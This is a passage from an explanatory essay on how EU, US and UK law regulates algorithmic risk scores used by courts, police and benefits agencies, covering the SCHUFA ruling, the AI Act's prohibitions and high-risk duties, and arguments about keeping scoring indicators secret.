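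Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. SCHUFA argued that the decision was the lender's refusal, not its own score. The CJEU (2023) disagreed. A low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score played a "determining role" and was itself the decision.

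The judges were worried that people would lose protection if only the refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know the formula. Once the score counts as the decision, it is unlawful unless a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and provides safeguards. Such a law must require appropriate statistical methods and measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination, and it must let people obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the result. The judges left it to a German court to decide whether German law met these conditions.

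The reasoning could apply to a benefits agency whose staff almost always follow a score, even though an official signs each decision, but this is unsettled. The judgment concerned separate companies, while an agency may both calculate a score and act on it. An agency might also argue that selecting someone for a check does not affect them significantly enough, although the Hague court's ruling on risk reports suggests otherwise. The GDPR also does not cover police work on criminal offences, which falls under a separate directive.

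It is also hard to prove that officials draw strongly on a score. In the Dane County trial, the judge's decisions matched the assessment almost as often when the judge had not seen it. The two can agree because they rely on the same evidence, not because the score influenced the judge, and few claimants will have a randomised trial to tell which explanation is right. An agency could also point to frequent overrides as proof of independence, even if its staff override the score for bad reasons.

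### The EU's ban on predicting offences from profiles

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, forbids using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits. The law firm Wiggin cites an example from the European Commission's guidelines, in which police predict criminal behaviour from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status alone. Another firm, Stevens & Bolton, says the guidelines also mention debt and number of children.

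The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the provision does not ban all crime prediction. Because of the word "solely", a system that also uses other evidence may be allowed. The Act also exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective facts linked to the crime. So police could use software to help assess a suspect whom a witness had placed at a burglary, but could not use it to pick out a likely burglar from his age and address alone.

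The ban also does not cover forecasts about places, companies or administrative offences, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. Predictive policing by district can therefore continue, despite the risk that patrols produce records that are then used to justify more patrols. A benefits agency could also avoid the ban if it looks for administrative rather than criminal breaches, even if its score uses the same personal details as a banned crime forecast.

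This rule restricts the basis for a prediction, so a profile that predicted burglary accurately would still be illegal. That fits the objection that people should not suffer for what others with similar records have done. According to Evans and Nance's *Prohibited Practices under the AI Act*, the bans took effect on 2 February 2025, with fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Such fines threaten companies, but a police force has no turnover, and the Act lets each member state decide how far to fine its public bodies.

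### High-risk systems and the impact assessment

The AI Act classifies most enforcement scores that it does not ban as *high-risk*, which means they are allowed but subject to duties. This category includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, and several kinds used in policing, migration control and the courts. Tax audits are an important exception. The Act's preamble says that systems used for administrative proceedings by tax authorities should not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems.

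These duties come closer than the court judgments to examining a score's objective. The developer must document what the system is designed to optimise and how much its parameters matter. It must also state its assumptions about what the training data measure, so a developer who used arrests as a proxy for offences would have to say so. The developer has to test the system, state its accuracy, look for bias in the data and design the system so that a person can oversee it, taking automation bias into account.

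The weakness is that, for most high-risk systems in public enforcement, developers assess their own compliance and provide the full documentation to regulators on request, not to the people scored. However, the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role when a decision based on its output significantly affects them. This right applies even if the decision was not fully automated, so it can help where an official used the score as advice.

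A public authority must also carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before it first uses most of these systems. It has to describe how and how often it will use the system, who the system is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee it, and what the authority will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. A benefits agency that did this honestly would have to consider what happens to a claimant whose payment stops before she can reply. But the agency need not justify each of the system's weights, and it must notify the regulator of the results but does not need approval. Amsterdam carried out a human rights assessment for Smart Check, but the bias that ended the project appeared only when the city tried the model on new applicants.

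The high-risk duties do not yet protect claimants. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as policing and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The ban on predicting offences from profiles remains in force.

### American and British rules

In the United States, the main rules for federal agencies' use of AI are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Its strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, a category in which DHS includes the Hurricane Score but not ELITE. An agency must test such a system before use, assess its purpose, data and likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who use it, provide human oversight, and offer people a review or appeal where appropriate. The agency must stop using a system that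 does not comply, but its chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

These duties would catch many faults, but agencies decide for themselves which of their systems are high-impact. The words "where appropriate" also matter, because DHS allows no individual appeal against a Hurricane Score. The memorandum does not bind state or county bodies, such as the Wisconsin courts that use COMPAS or the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County.

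British law depends much more on the official. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the restriction on solely automated decisions with a more permissive one. Authorities may now make most significant decisions by computer alone if they tell the person, let her respond, and allow her to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The safeguards apply only if the decision had no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

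This partly matches the definition of human input that Veale recommended. It also means that these safeguards could cease to apply to Universal Credit cases if staff decide every one, as the DWP has promised, and their involvement is meaningful. A claimant would still have her ordinary rights under benefits law and public law, but she could not use this Act to contest the score just because it had the wrong target.

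| Rule | Objective and weights | Error rates | The human's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | Weights stay secret, with a warning that the tool was built for another purpose | Warnings only | The judge must give independent reasons |
| SyRI judgment | Outsiders must be able to check them, or other safeguards must compensate | No limit set | A secret human check is not enough |
| SCHUFA judgment | People can ask for the logic behind the score | The authorising law must require steps to reduce errors | Decides whether the score counts as a decision |
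| AI Act ban | Forbids certain grounds for prediction | Not examined | A human assessment based on facts can be exempt |
| AI Act high-risk duties | Developers must document them | Developers must test and declare accuracy | Staff must be able to oversee the system |
| US memorandum | Agencies must assess purpose and data | Agencies must test and monitor | Agencies must train staff and provide oversight |
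| UK 2025 Act | Not examined | Not examined | Decides whether the safeguards apply |

Even the most demanding of these rules mainly require an authority to record its objective. None requires a system that recommends sanctions to exclude options that deny the person notice or a hearing. The duty to provide notice and a hearing comes from older law, such as *Goldberg v. Kelly*, and claimants usually have to enforce it after the agency has acted.

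### Secrecy and gaming

Companies that sell scores keep their formulas secret to protect them from competitors. Public authorities more often say that people would game a score they understood. The Dutch State gave this reason for withholding SyRI's indicators, and the DWP makes a similar argument about its Universal Credit model.

The worry is reasonable for some indicators. One of the Dutch examples was a person with several lock-up garages who registers many vehicles in a short time, which might point to undeclared trading. Suppose this indicator flags 100 people, 40 of whom are hiding income. If the government publishes the indicator and 30 of those 40 register their vehicles under relatives' names, it flags 70 people, 10 of whom are hiding income. Its success rate falls from 40 to 14 per cent, and it still flags the 60 honest people.

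Other indicators are safer to publish, because the easiest way to avoid a flag is to obey the law. In another Dutch example, a welfare recipient has savings in an account that the tax authority knows about but the welfare office does not, and she can escape suspicion by declaring it. Loomis's 12 arrests were in the past, so knowing their weight would not have helped him change them. Both examples support Jorgensen's case for publishing criteria that are hard to evade. An agency can also publish a model's target, its error rates and the results of random checks without telling anyone how to avoid selection.

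The risk of gaming is an even weaker reason to withhold the model from a court, because a judge can examine the indicators in private without revealing them to people who might use them to hide income. Yet the Dutch State gave the court no information it could use to verify the State's account of SyRI.

An Austrian case shows why someone independent needs to check automated assessments. A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, but the information the agency then gave her indicated that she had very good credit. The CJEU held that a person in her position can ask for an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to challenge the decision.

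The Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises the claimant's right as a right to an explanation rather than to disclosure of the algorithm. Where trade secrets prevent disclosure to her, a court or regulator can examine the information privately. A benefits agency could use the same arrangement for indicators that people might game. But this right covers automated decisions, so a claimant whose score only advised an official would first have to show that the official drew strongly on it. National law can also restrict the right for purposes such as tax enforcement.

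Private examination keeps the indicators secret but excludes the person who knows the facts best. A judge can see that a model gives 20 points for an undeclared partner, but the claimant may be the only one who knows that the man registered at her address moved out last year. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited an earlier ruling that nobody is better placed than the defendant to correct a sentencing report. An agency can address this by telling each person, once a check begins, which facts led to it and giving her time to answer before it takes anything away. She has already been selected by then, so the disclosure does little to help her avoid the check.
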